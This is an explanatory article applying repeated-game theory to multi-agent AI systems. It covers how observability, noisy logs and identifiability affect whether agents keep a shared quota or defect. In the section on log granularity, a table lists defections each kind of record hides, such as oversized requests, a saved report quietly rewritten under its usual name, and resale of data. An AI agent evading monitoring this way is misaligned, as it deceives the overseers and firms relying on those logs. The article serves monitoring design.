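# How the observability of agents' actions affects cooperation and defection in multi-agent AI systems

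## Why agents cooperate when their actions can be seen

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on other systems, for example by querying databases, sending messages, placing orders or running code. When agents that work for different owners share a resource or a market, their goals partly conflict, and one agent can often gain by breaking an arrangement that serves all of them. Whether it gains depends partly on observability, the extent to which other agents, or the people who supervise them, can find out what an agent did. The theory behind this predates AI agents and comes from the study of repeated games, in which economists ask why rivals often keep agreements they cannot enforce in court.

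### Two agents and a quota

Suppose two firms each run an agent that uses the same data service. Heavy demand slows the service for everyone, so the agents have agreed on a quota under which each may send a fixed number of requests per round, which might be a day. Every round, each agent either keeps to the quota or exceeds it, without knowing what the other will do. Each then gets a payoff, which measures how far the round advances its goal. If both keep to the quota, each gets 3. If only one exceeds it, that agent gets 5 and the other, whose requests wait in a queue, gets 0. If both exceed it, the service becomes very slow and each gets 1.

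| Payoffs (first agent, second agent) | Second keeps to the quota | Second exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps to the quota | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First exceeds it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such puzzles at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. The first agent does better by exceeding the quota whatever the second does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the second keeps to the quota, and 1 instead of 0 if the second exceeds it. The same is true for the second agent, so both exceed the quota and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 by keeping to it. In a single round, this outcome is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which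 neither agent can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Here, an agent "cooperates" by keeping to the quota and "defects" by exceeding it. Neither term implies praise or blame, because cooperation means keeping to an arrangement that benefits the agents who are party to it, whoever else gains or loses. A quota that keeps a shared service usable may benefit every other customer too. If the agents instead agreed to hold back supply to keep a product expensive, their payoffs could be the same four numbers, but buyers would pay more. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) starts from George Stigler's 1964 study of secret price cutting among firms that try to collude, where the defector is the firm that sells at a lower price.

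### What repetition changes

In a single round, an agent has no reason to keep to the quota. If two agents expect to meet again and can see each other's actions, each can base its later actions on what the other did. A strategy is a rule that specifies what an agent does after every possible history. An agent using tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy, keeps to the quota in the first round and then copies the other agent's action from the previous round. An agent using grim trigger also starts by keeping to the quota, but after any breach it exceeds the quota in every later round.

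The strength of such threats depends on how much future payoffs count. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and a payoff of 3 in the round after that is worth 2.43. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that δ can also be read as the probability that there will be another round, with little mathematical difference. A low δ can therefore describe an impatient agent or a patient one whose deployment may end at any time.

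Now let both agents play grim trigger and let each see every action. An agent that keeps to the quota forever gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that exceeds it today gets 5 once. From tomorrow the other agent exceeds the quota in every round, the best reply is to do the same, and both get 1 per round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping to the quota is at least as good as breaching it when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. Delaying the breach does not help, because the agent would face the same comparison later.

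The general form needs two quantities. Let g be what one round of defection adds to the defector's payoff (here 5 − 3 = 2), and let ℓ be what each round of punishment takes away from the cooperative payoff (here 3 − 1 = 2). The defector gains g once and loses ℓ in every round from the next one on, a stream worth ℓδ/(1 − δ) today. The loss outweighs the gain when ℓδ ≥ g(1 − δ), which rearranges to

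**δ ≥ g/(g + ℓ).**

With the quota payoffs, this is 2/4, or 1/2. If a breach earned 4 extra instead of 2, δ would have to be at least 2/3. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) derive the same condition in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, with payoffs scaled so that ℓ equals 1. They note that grim trigger is the harshest punishment available in this game, so no other threat can hold both agents to the quota in every round when δ is below the threshold.

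A threat must also be one that the agents would carry out. Grim trigger meets this condition because, after a breach, each agent expects the other to exceed the quota for good, and its best reply is to exceed it too. Game theorists call strategies subgame-perfect if they remain best replies to each other after every history. Tit-for-tat is a milder threat but, by this standard, a less credible one. An agent that breaks the quota once and then returns to it gains 2 in that round and gets 0 instead of 3 in the next, so the threat deters it only if 3δ ≥ 2, that is, if δ is at least 2/3. But when δ is higher than 2/3, the wronged agent does better to ignore a single breach and collect 3 a round than to retaliate and start a cycle in which the two take turns getting 5 and 0. Tit-for-tat owes much of its fame to winning two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In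 the closest replication, some twenty years later, it came fourteenth out of fifty.

Repetition can sustain many outcomes besides cooperation, a result known as the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves that in a two-player game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the other could hold it down to. James Friedman proved an earlier version in which the only punishment needed is permanent reversion to the one-round equilibrium, as in grim trigger. In the quota game the floor is 1, since an agent can always get at least that by exceeding the quota. The theorem therefore allows both agents to average 3, but it also allows the first agent to exceed the quota every third round while the second never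 does, for averages of about 3.7 and 2. The second agent accepts this because its alternative is an average of 1. Both agents exceeding the quota in every round also remains an equilibrium at any δ. The theorem identifies which outcomes agents can sustain when their actions are observable, but not which one they will reach.

Laboratory evidence from people supports this. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers with 2,415 subjects who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with every action visible and a random ending. By the seventh repeated game, 49% cooperated in the first round where δ was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it was not. About half still defected in the first case, partly because they doubted the other player would cooperate. With the quota payoffs, an agent that thinks the other player is equally likely to use grim trigger or constant defection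 does better by starting with cooperation only if δ is at least 0.6. Where δ passed this stricter test, 56% of the subjects cooperated in the seventh game and 63% in the fifteenth.

### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

The argument so far assumed that another round was always possible. Suppose instead that both agents know their access to the data service ends after ten rounds. In round ten, neither agent can retaliate later, so both exceed the quota. In round nine, both know they will exceed the quota in round ten whatever they do now, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter them then either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round and works for any known number of rounds. With a constant δ below 1, the relationship will almost certainly end too, but the agents never reach a round they know is the last.

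The argument holds only if each player is certain that the other is rational, that the other is certain of this in turn, and so on. Each must stay certain even after a long run of cooperation that the argument had ruled out. But if the first agent sees even a small chance that the second is playing something like tit-for-tat regardless of the end date, it may do best to cooperate until the end is near. Fudenberg and Maskin show that such doubts, however small, can restore the whole range of outcomes in the folk theorem if the game is long enough and the modeler can choose what kind of irrationality the players suspect.

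Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, ran experiments comparing games that ended at random with games of fixed length, and found that people were significantly less opportunistic when the ending was random. A later survey describes a collapse of cooperation near the end as a hallmark of fixed-length games, but it also cites a public goods experiment in which a random ending did not raise contributions overall. Agents under a contract with a fixed expiry date are probably most likely to defect in its last days, and leaving open the possibility of renewal would help.

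### Perfect, public and private monitoring

According to *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023), long-run relationships can support outcomes that a single round would not, such as keeping to the quota, only if agents are patient and their actions are monitored, so that later play can depend on present conduct. The condition δ ≥ g/(g + ℓ) specifies how patient agents must be and assumes that their actions are monitored. Monitoring here means any way an agent or an overseer learns what other agents did, and theorists distinguish three kinds.

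Under perfect monitoring, everyone sees every action. In the data service example, the service would publish exactly how many requests each agent sent after each round. Under public monitoring, everyone sees the same imperfect signal, such as a usage report from a meter that sometimes misreads. The report may be wrong about who exceeded the quota, but both agents read the same report and know that they do, so they can at least agree on when punishment should start. Under private monitoring, each agent sees only its own signal. Suppose the service publishes no report, and the first agent notices that its requests are coming back slowly. The second agent may have exceeded the quota, or the network may have been slow. The second agent doesn't know what the first noticed, so it may mistake retaliation for an unprovoked breach. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori,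 2001) attributes the mathematical difficulty of this case to the lack of any information that the players have in common.

In an experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, people played three versions of the same prisoner's dilemma, with the same expected payoffs, that differed only in how actions were monitored. Under perfect monitoring, each player saw the other's action. In the other two versions, each action produced a signal that was correct 90% of the time. Both players saw both signals under public monitoring, while under private monitoring each saw only the signal about the other's action. The subjects cooperated in all three versions but used different strategies in each. When signals were imperfect, they tended to overlook a single signal of defection, which makes sense when one signal in ten is false. Such errors also change the condition for cooperation itself.

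### Peers and overseers

A record changes what an agent has reason to do only if somebody reads it and can respond. The reader can be a peer or an overseer. A peer is another agent in the same interaction, and in the quota example it can respond only through its own conduct in later rounds. An overseer is a person, platform or system that supervises the agents from outside, such as the data service, the staff of one of the firms, or a regulator. An overseer can usually respond in other ways, such as throttling an account or charging for a breach, and these can work even if the interaction isn't repeated. If every breach were certain to incur a charge of more than 2, keeping to the quota would be the better choice in a single round, whatever the other agent did.

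A log's effect on cooperation may therefore depend on which audience can read it. If the data service keeps its usage figures private, the agents cannot use them to decide when to retaliate, and restraint depends on what the service does. Sugaya and Wolitzky analyse an extreme version that they call the blind game. The players see nothing, and a neutral mediator receives all the signals and privately recommends an action to each player before each round. Every equilibrium outcome that players could reach by reading the signals themselves can also arise in the blind game. Hiding the record from peers thus need not reduce cooperation, at least when the party that holds it is neutral and gives suitable advice. A data service with its own commercial interests might not meet either condition. There can also be good reason to hide a record from peers, since a log that lets agents enforce a quota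 also lets them enforce a price-fixing agreement.

### How an AI agent's position differs from a person's

Most of this theory was developed to explain the behaviour of people, firms and states. An AI agent acts through software that can record what it does. The interface to the data service, for example, can easily store the content, time and account of each request. Few human employees are observed so completely. But an operator can also copy an agent, rename it or run a thousand instances at once, and grim trigger relies on the agent that exceeded the quota yesterday being the same one that returns today. If the operator can drop an account after a breach and open a new one the next morning, nobody bears the punishment ℓ, however exact the log is. It is also unclear whose δ belongs in the condition. An instance that shuts down when its task is finished may be in its last round from the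 start, while the firm that runs it expects to use the data service for years. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists the discount factor among the properties that researchers should study in agents directly.

Software agents can also be visible to one another in a way that people cannot. The philosopher Peter Danielson modelled players of the prisoner's dilemma as programs that can read and run one another, so that each responds to the other's rule of conduct before either has acted. Some of his programs cooperate with copies of themselves even in a single round, when there is no later round in which to punish defection. But two programs that each try to do the opposite of the other would probably loop forever and never move. Other agents also cannot simply read a rule of conduct from a language model's weights, so for current agents the record of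 past actions remains the main evidence.

Small games are a weak test of whether such agents respond to that evidence as the theory assumes. The Cooperative AI Foundation, drawing on a 2025 workshop, objected that the prisoner's dilemma was very likely in language models' training data, that irrelevant changes in wording affected the models' choices, and that agents at the time were too poor at pursuing goals for a cooperative move to reveal much about strategy. Agents have become more capable since, which weakens the last objection more than the first two. The inequality predicts the behavior of an agent that weighs its payoffs, and how closely a given agent fits that description has to be tested separately.

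## How errors in a shared record weaken cooperation

The threshold δ ≥ g/(g + ℓ) applies when each agent sees exactly what the other did. Suppose instead that monitoring is public but imperfect. After each round, the data service publishes one entry, either "clean" or "breach". The entry shows a breach with probability q if one agent exceeded the quota and with probability p if neither did. A perfect record has q = 1 and p = 0, and a record is of some use as long as q > p. The entry does not name an agent, so both agents can only respond to it in the same way.

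For the record to matter, an agent must also be unable to work out from its own payoff what the record missed. In the original table, an agent that kept to the quota and got 0 would know that the other had exceeded it. So 3, 5, 0 and 1 are now average payoffs, and an agent's payoff in a given round depends only on its own action and the entry. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) makes the same assumption about firms that agree to disclose their security breaches to one another while a fallible public monitor rates their honesty. In the quota game with q = 0.9 and p = 0.1, an agent that keeps to the quota might get 3.375 when the entry is clean and −0.375 when it shows a breach of the quota. That averages 3 if the other agent also kept to the quota and 0 if it did not. Payoffs could work this way if the entry reports how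 slow the service was, since slowness is also all that the agents experience.

### How accurate the record has to be

Let both agents use grim trigger, with the first breach entry, true or false, as the event that ends cooperation. It helps to measure payoffs as averages per round, by multiplying the discounted total by 1 − δ, so that 3 in every round comes to an average of 3. The current round then has weight 1 − δ and everything after it has weight δ. If v is the average payoff while cooperation lasts, then

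v = (1 − δ)·3 + δ[(1 − p)v + p·1].

The agent gets 3 today. With probability 1 − p the entry is clean and tomorrow looks just like today. With probability p the entry shows a breach that never happened, and the agent gets 1 in every later round. Solving for v gives

v − 1 = 2(1 − δ)/[1 − δ(1 − p)],

where the 2 is the quantity ℓ, the per-round loss from punishment.

An agent that exceeds the quota today gains g, with weight 1 − δ. It also raises the chance of a breach entry from p to q, and a breach entry costs it v − 1 from tomorrow on. Keeping to the quota is at least as good when δ(q − p)(v − 1) ≥ (1 − δ)g. Substituting the expression for v − 1 and cancelling 1 − δ gives

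**δ ≥ g/[g(1 − p) + (q − p)ℓ].**

Checking a single breach is enough, because an agent that breaches and still gets a clean entry faces the same comparison in the next round. When q = 1 and p = 0, the condition reduces to the earlier one. In the quota game, where g and ℓ are both 2, the general condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2p).

| Detection probability q | False-alarm probability p | Lowest δ at which grim trigger works |
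|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | none below 1 |

Enough patience can make up for missed breaches, as long as the record catches some of them. If it catches only one breach in twenty and never raises a false alarm, grim trigger still works at a discount factor δ of about 0.95 or more, because each breach risks ending cooperation permanently. False alarms do more damage. They make the record's entry depend less on whether an agent actually breached, and they shorten the cooperation that an agent would risk by breaching. This is why the false-alarm rate p counts twice in the quota formula.

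In the last row of the table, grim trigger fails however patient the agents are. The condition can hold for some δ below 1 only if q/p is greater than 1 + g/ℓ. In the quota game, this means that a breach entry must be more than twice as likely after a real breach as after none. A more sensitive meter is therefore no improvement if its false alarms rise in proportion. A record with q = 0.8 and p = 0.4 cannot support grim trigger at all. A record with q = 0.04 and p = 0.01 can, but only for agents with δ of about 0.98 or higher.

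### What false alarms cost

A record accurate enough to deter breaches can still lower the agents' payoffs through false alarms. When grim trigger deters breaches, neither agent exceeds the quota while cooperation lasts, so the first breach entry is always false, and it ends cooperation for good. On average, this entry appears after 100 rounds if p is 0.01 and after ten if p is 0.1. At δ = 0.9, the average payoff falls from 3 with no false alarms to about 2.83 when p is 0.01 and 2.05 when p is 0.1. The agents would get 1 without any cooperation, so a false-alarm rate of one in ten removes nearly half of the gain from cooperation.

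More patient agents do worse under this arrangement. With p = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, the average is only 1.18, because most of the future these agents care about comes after the first false alarm. Better detection does not raise these averages, since q does not appear in the formula for v. It does make breaches riskier than deterrence requires, so the punishment could be milder.

### Punishments that end

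One milder punishment is to stop cooperating for a fixed number of rounds and then resume cooperating. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, built a theory of cartels on this idea. In their model, several firms sell the same product and have agreed to restrict output. No firm can see how much the others produce, but all of them see the market price, which falls when total output rises and also moves with demand shocks that nobody observes directly. If the price drops below an agreed trigger price, every firm switches for a fixed number of rounds to its Cournot output, the quantity that is its best reply to the others' output in a single round. The firms then return to restricted output, whatever prices did in the meantime.

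The same scheme works in the quota game with δ = 0.9, q = 0.9 and p = 0.1. After each breach entry, both agents exceed the quota for a set number of rounds. One round of punishment is too short to deter defection, since a defector gains 2 immediately and loses only about 1.32 in expectation afterwards. Two rounds raise the expected loss to about 2.34, which is enough. The average payoff is then about 2.71, compared with 2.05 under grim trigger. Cooperation lasts ten rounds on average before a false alarm triggers two rounds of punishment, so in the long run the agents spend about one round in six punishing each other when neither has defected.

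Green and Porter stress that in their model no firm ever defects. Each firm can work out what its rivals find most profitable, so it learns about demand from a low price but nothing about their conduct. The firms still start a price war, although they all know that none of them caused the low price. If they planned to treat it as a false alarm and carry on, they would remove the deterrent to defection. Similarly, if the agents in the quota game planned to overlook breach entries because neither had a reason to breach, each would then have one, because exceeding the quota would go unpunished. Nor does an agent gain by sitting out a punishment on its own, for the same reason as under grim trigger.

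Because firms can vary output by small amounts, each firm in the cartel must have nothing to gain from producing slightly more or less than its share. The extra profit from producing slightly more must therefore equal the added risk of a price war times the cost of one. Green and Porter report that such a cartel does best by giving up some profit in normal periods so that price wars can be shorter or rarer. The data service's customers might do the same by agreeing on a looser quota. They would then have less to gain from a breach, so deterring one would take less punishment.

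The model fits only some markets. The firms must all see the same variable, or they could not agree on whether a price war was under way. They must also be unable to punish a suspect alone, because a firm that floods the market hurts everyone in it. Finally, the price must be an imperfect guide to conduct. Where a few large contracts go to public tender, every breach is obvious and the firms never have to carry out their threat of a price war. In this model, repeated price wars are part of how a working cartel keeps its members in line, though economists had often read them as a series of failed attempts to form one. By the same reasoning, an observer who sees two agents exceed their quota for two rounds out of every twelve can't conclude that their agreement has broken down.

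### Today's payoff and a promised future

Fixed-length punishments are one possibility among many. Agents could also vary the length, count earlier entries or restart under different terms, and nobody could check every such strategy one by one. Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, found a way round this. They split a player's average payoff v into what it gets today and the future it can expect after each possible entry:

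**v = (1 − δ)u + δE[w(y)].**

Here u is today's expected payoff, y is the entry, w(y) is the promise, meaning the average payoff that the strategies yield from tomorrow on if that entry appears, and E is the average over entries, given what the players do today. The split is valid if no player can gain by acting differently today, counting the effect on tomorrow's promise, and if each promise is itself a payoff that the players could sustain from that point on, since otherwise nobody would believe it. The 1990 article calls a set of payoffs self-generating if every payoff in it splits in this way into actions today and promises taken from the same set. All the payoffs in such a set are equilibrium payoffs, so they can be found by solving a series of one-round problems instead of searching over endless strategies.

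The method gives the best that the two agents in the quota game can do, provided that they treat each other alike after every entry and don't randomise their actions. A clean entry can promise at most the best average v, and a breach entry must promise less. To deter a breach, the difference d between the two promises has to satisfy δ(q − p)d ≥ (1 − δ)g. Any larger difference would only make false alarms more expensive. With the smallest difference that works, the split becomes

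v = 3 − gp/(q − p).

For q = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the best average is 2.75, slightly higher than with two rounds of punishment. For q = 0.5 and p = 0.25, it is 1, the same as with no cooperation at all, so milder punishments don't help in the case where grim trigger failed. The discount factor no longer appears in the formula. It still affects whether the agents can cooperate, but once they can, more patience doesn't raise the best average.

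The agents can deliver the lower promise by using the harshest punishment rarely, which does as well as using any milder one more often. This follows from the bang-bang property, proved by Pearce and colleagues, which lets the agents consider only promises at the extremes of what is sustainable. In the quota game at δ = 0.9, each breach entry could set off a random draw that both agents see. With probability of about 0.16, the draw ends cooperation for good. Otherwise, the agents carry on as if the entry had been clean. This yields exactly 2.75.

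With a graded signal such as a price, the severe punishment can be better than the mild one. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes a survey by Pearce on why the best cartel scheme of this type either restarts after a period or moves straight to the worst equilibrium. A milder punishment would have to cover a wider range of prices to deter as much, and the added prices would be weaker evidence of bad conduct. If a data service reported a usage figure instead of a yes-or-no entry, its customers would face the same choice. They would do best to ignore moderately suspicious figures and react strongly to the few that a real breach makes much more likely.

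According to the 1990 article, the split also implies that, under the article's assumptions, the set of average payoffs players can sustain never shrinks as δ rises, so more patient players can do at least as well as less patient ones. This is consistent with patient agents doing poorly under grim trigger above, because they could have chosen a milder scheme. At δ = 0.99, a draw that ends cooperation with a much smaller probability would again give them 2.75.

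### A loss that patience does not remove

Under perfect monitoring, the folk theorem implies that sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to an efficient outcome, meaning one where no change would benefit one player without hurting another. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) showed that an imperfect shared record can leave a gap between what players achieve and efficient outcomes, however patient the players are.

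In their example, two partners work on a project in each period, and neither sees how hard the other works. The project either succeeds or fails, and the probability of success is the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner and failure 0, while an effort of a reduces that partner's payoff by ka². With k = 2.8, a partner who considers only its own payoff in a single period chooses an effort of about 0.18, and each partner expects a payoff of 0.27. If both instead chose about 0.36, each would expect 0.36, the most they can each get if their payoffs are equal.

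At that higher effort, the project still fails 29% of the time when nobody has shirked. Punishing failure harshly enough to keep both partners working this hard would cut each partner's average payoff to about 0.07, less than they get with no punishments. In the best equilibrium, each partner puts in an effort of 0.5. Success is then certain, so a failure would prove that somebody shirked, and the partners never have to carry out their threat to fall back on the single-period effort after a failure. But both work harder than is worthwhile, and each gets 0.30. Radner and colleagues prove that the partners' payoffs cannot average more than this at any δ below 1. Their published proof covers strategies without randomisation. They state that the result extends to randomised strategies but omit the argument, which they describe as lengthy.

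The difficulty is that the same signal has to motivate both partners. If a partner's effort is hidden, its future has to be worse after a failure and better after a success. When both partners' efforts are hidden, both have to be rewarded at the same time, and near the efficient frontier there are no further gains to reward them with. If only one side's conduct is uncertain, the other side can provide the reward and receive the penalty, so little value is lost. For example, an agent whose usage the service measures imperfectly could earn credits from the service after clean entries and pay fees to it after bad ones, as long as the agent can verify that the service honours the deal. Two agents can transfer gains and losses between themselves in a similar way once the record helps them tell which of them deviated. Naghizadeh and Liu rely on this when they show that patient firms can come close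 to full disclosure.

The gap also disappears if the players do not discount future payoffs. Radner (1986), in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, finds that partners who care only about their long-run average payoff can sustain efficient effort. A punishment of any finite length does not change that average, so they can wait for as much evidence as they like before punishing, and then punish for as long as they like. In the 1986 example, the best average for an agent with δ = 0.999 is still 0.30, even though such an agent barely discounts.

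Designers will rarely know an agent's δ exactly, which limits the strategies they can rely on. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ. Under perfect monitoring, players restricted to these strategies can still reach a wide range of payoffs. The restriction limits them more under imperfect public monitoring and most under private monitoring, because randomised actions become more important as information gets worse. A player randomises only if it is exactly indifferent between its options, and a small change in δ can upset that balance. The simple schemes in the quota game avoid this problem. Grim trigger, for instance, deters breaches at any δ above its threshold.

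### Impatience measured against detectability

The results so far concern particular strategies or particular games. Sugaya and Wolitzky give a limit that applies to every strategy and to any record in which all entries can occur whatever the players do. It holds even if a neutral mediator reads the record on the players' behalf, as in their blind game. In any equilibrium, what a player could gain by deviating satisfies

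**gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].**

The gain and the other two quantities are averages over the whole course of play, with later rounds counting for less. Payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff changes from round to round. Detectability measures how differently the record behaves when the player deviates. For the two-entry record, comparing an agent that exceeds the quota with one that keeps to it, detectability is

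(q − p)²/[p(1 − p)].

This is about 7.1 for q = 0.9 and p = 0.1, 1/3 for q = 0.5 and p = 0.25, and 0.01 for q = 0.5 and p = 0.45.

The bound holds because a record can deter a breach only if the entry varies with the player's action and the player's future payoff varies with the entry. If the entry hardly depends on the action, only large swings in future payoffs can deter a breach, and those swings have to come soon because the player discounts later payoffs. The size of the swings is limited because payoffs in a game have a fixed range. The inequality also shows that Green and Porter's unprovoked punishments are one example of a more general result. If two agents kept to the quota in every round, their payoffs would always average 3, so the variance and the right-hand side would both be zero. But exceeding the quota would gain them 2, which violates the inequality. Agents with an imperfect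 record therefore cannot sustain full cooperation, whatever strategy they use.

The effect of repetition depends on the ratio of detectability to the discount rate, 1 − δ. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when this ratio is very small, every equilibrium is close to an equilibrium of a single round, so repetition achieves almost nothing. In the quota game, the agents then exceed the quota nearly all the time. Detectability depends on the square of q − p. If p stays the same and the difference between q and p halves, detectability falls to a quarter, so 1 − δ must also fall to a quarter to keep the ratio the same. If δ is the chance of another round, the expected number of rounds must then quadruple, for example from ten to forty.

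Their worked example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets −1. The record has a separate entry for each player, and both entries are equally likely to be correct. At δ = 0.9, if entries are correct 90% of the time, the bound on the players' average payoff is 0.997, barely below the 1 they would get from full cooperation. The bound drops to 0.87 at 60% accuracy and to 0.5 at 55%. At 51% accuracy, the players could not average more than 0.5 even at δ = 0.99. These are upper bounds, so the highest average the players can achieve may be lower.

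A partial converse gives conditions under which cooperation is possible. Nearly every outcome that improves on the single-round equilibrium can be sustained if detectability is much larger than the discount rate, no entry is too rare relative to that rate, and all players see the same record, with an independent signal about each of them. The separate signals matter. With a single entry that names neither agent, and q = 0.5 and p = 0.25, detectability is a third, so the general bound doesn't exclude cooperation by very patient agents. But neither grim trigger nor any milder punishment that treats both agents alike can support it.

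Cooperation becomes harder to sustain as more agents share a record. Sugaya and Wolitzky, in *Repeated games with many players*, study large groups in which chance disturbs each player's action independently. They take the record's channel capacity, the most information it can carry about the players' actions, and divide it by the number of players. Cooperation is impossible if the result is much smaller than the discount rate. A single clean-or-breach entry carries at most one bit. For a thousand agents, that is at most a thousandth of a bit each, far below the discount rate of 0.1 when δ is 0.9. A service that adds customers without publishing more about them may therefore grow too large to sustain a quota that two agents could keep.

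## How finely and how soon actions are recorded

A data service that publishes only a single entry, "clean" or "breach", reveals almost as little as it can about its customers. It could also publish the total number of requests, a count for each agent, or a list of every request and what it triggered, either immediately or weeks later. The record's detail determines which breaches anyone can respond to, and its timing determines how much an agent can gain before the response comes.

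### What a record can tell apart

A record links actions to log entries. If a is the list of all the agents' actions in a round, entry y appears with probability P(y | a). The granularity of the record is how finely this rule separates one action from another. Suppose agent i is meant to take action aᵢ and takes aᵢ′ instead, while the others' actions a₋ᵢ stay the same. This deviation is undetectable if

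**P(y | aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) = P(y | aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every entry y.**

The definition compares probabilities because a noisy record can show the same entry after different actions and still be useful, as long as the frequencies of entries depend on the action. If they don't, nobody who relies on the record can make the agent's future depend on what it did. The agent will then deviate whenever doing so increases its payoff in the current round, whatever its δ.

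Applying this to real logs requires a more specific quota. Suppose three agents share the data service and each may send 100 requests per round. The quota is meant to limit the load on the service, and the agents have also agreed not to pass data on to other firms. An agent can break this arrangement by sending 150 requests, or by sending 100 requests that each ask for ten thousand rows of data instead of ten. It can also rewrite a saved report to search the whole database and run it under the usual name, or resell the data it downloads.

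| What the log contains | Defections it shows | Defections it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Total use only | That the agents together sent 350 requests | Who sent too many; an excess that another agent's quiet day offsets; oversized requests |
| Use per agent | Which agent sent 150 | Oversized requests within the quota |
| Each call with its arguments | Which agent asked for ten thousand rows | A familiar call that now does something else, such as the rewritten report |
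| Each call with its effects | How many rows each call returned and how long the service worked on it | Anything outside the service, such as resale |

The arguments of a call are the inputs that the agent supplies with it. How much they reveal depends on the tool interface, the fixed set of calls through which an agent acts on other systems. Even the most detailed of the four logs leaves one defection undetectable, because an agent that resells its data produces the same entries as one that doesn't. A longer log is also not necessarily more granular. A log that times every request to the millisecond but omits the arguments would be very long, yet it wouldn't distinguish a request for ten rows from a request for ten thousand. A designer has to start from the defections that would benefit an agent and check whether each one changes the entries. Recording more than this requires can do harm,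 because longer histories can confuse the language models that have to read them.

### Knowing who did it

A total of 350 requests in the log means that at least one agent broke the quota. If there were only two agents, each could subtract its own requests from an exact total to learn how many the other made, although an overseer reading the same log could not. With three agents, subtraction gives only the combined requests of the other two. An agent that kept to the quota therefore can't tell which of the others broke it, and can't prove to them that it kept to the quota itself.

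The agents can then only punish collectively, for example by all exceeding the quota for two rounds. Those who kept to the quota lose as much as the one who didn't. If ten agents share the service and each loses 2 per round of punishment, the nine who kept to the quota lose a total of 18 each round, while the defector loses 2. If the punishment follows a false alarm, the agents lose a total of 20 each round though none of them did anything wrong.

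Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed when players can avoid this waste by extending the folk theorem to noisy public records that satisfy certain conditions. The blog post *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005), which draws on a survey by Pearce, distinguishes two of these conditions. Individual full rank requires each of a player's actions to produce a distribution of entries in the record that no mixture of that player's other actions could produce. Pairwise identifiability concerns who deviated, and requires that for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same distribution of entries as a deviation by the other. The theorem requires pairwise identifiability to hold only for some combinations of actions.

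A clean-or-breach entry fails the pairwise condition even if one agent's breaches are easier to catch. Suppose a breach by the first agent raises the chance of a breach entry from 0.1 to 0.9, while a breach by the second raises it only to 0.5. If the first agent breaches in half of all rounds, breach entries appear half the time, the same rate as if the second agent breached in every round. No amount of data would separate the two cases. A third possible entry solves the problem if one entry means that the first agent probably exceeded the quota and another means that the second probably did. Pairwise full rank, the usual sufficient condition, requires at least m + n − 1 possible entries for two players with m and n actions, so the quota game needs at least three.

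Naming a suspect helps because the punishment can then move value from one agent to another instead of destroying it. After an entry against the first agent, the service's customers could lower that agent's quota for a few rounds and give the capacity to the second. If the entry is false, the first agent's loss is largely the second agent's gain, and over many rounds such errors roughly even out. With one shared entry, q = 0.9 and p = 0.1, two agents that treat each other alike can't average more than 2.75, however patient they are. With a separate entry for each agent and the same error rates, the 1994 theorem applies, and sufficiently patient agents can come as close as they like to 3 each. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-then-Punish* that the theorem doesn't supply a ready-made strategy.

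### When a more informative record helps

A total can be computed from counts per agent, and those counts from a list of calls. Statisticians call one signal a garbling of another if it can be produced from the second signal alone, by discarding detail or adding noise. The second signal is then more informative in the sense defined by the statistician David Blackwell. Each of the four logs is more informative in this sense than the one before it.

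Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that making a public signal more informative never shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs and may enlarge it. Intuitively, players with the better signal could add noise to it themselves, using a random draw that all of them see, and then play as they would with the worse one. In the quota game, flipping one entry in ten of the record at random lowers the detection probability q from 0.9 to 0.82 and raises the false-alarm probability p from 0.1 to 0.18. By the formula v = 3 − gp/(q − p), the best average under equal treatment then drops from 2.75 to about 2.44.

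The blog post *Information in Repeated Games* (2005) applies the theorem to Green and Porter's cartel. If demand became less random, the firms could infer more about one another's output from prices and sustain a wider range of profits, which buyers would not welcome. The larger set of sustainable outcomes can also include more unequal arrangements between the agents themselves.

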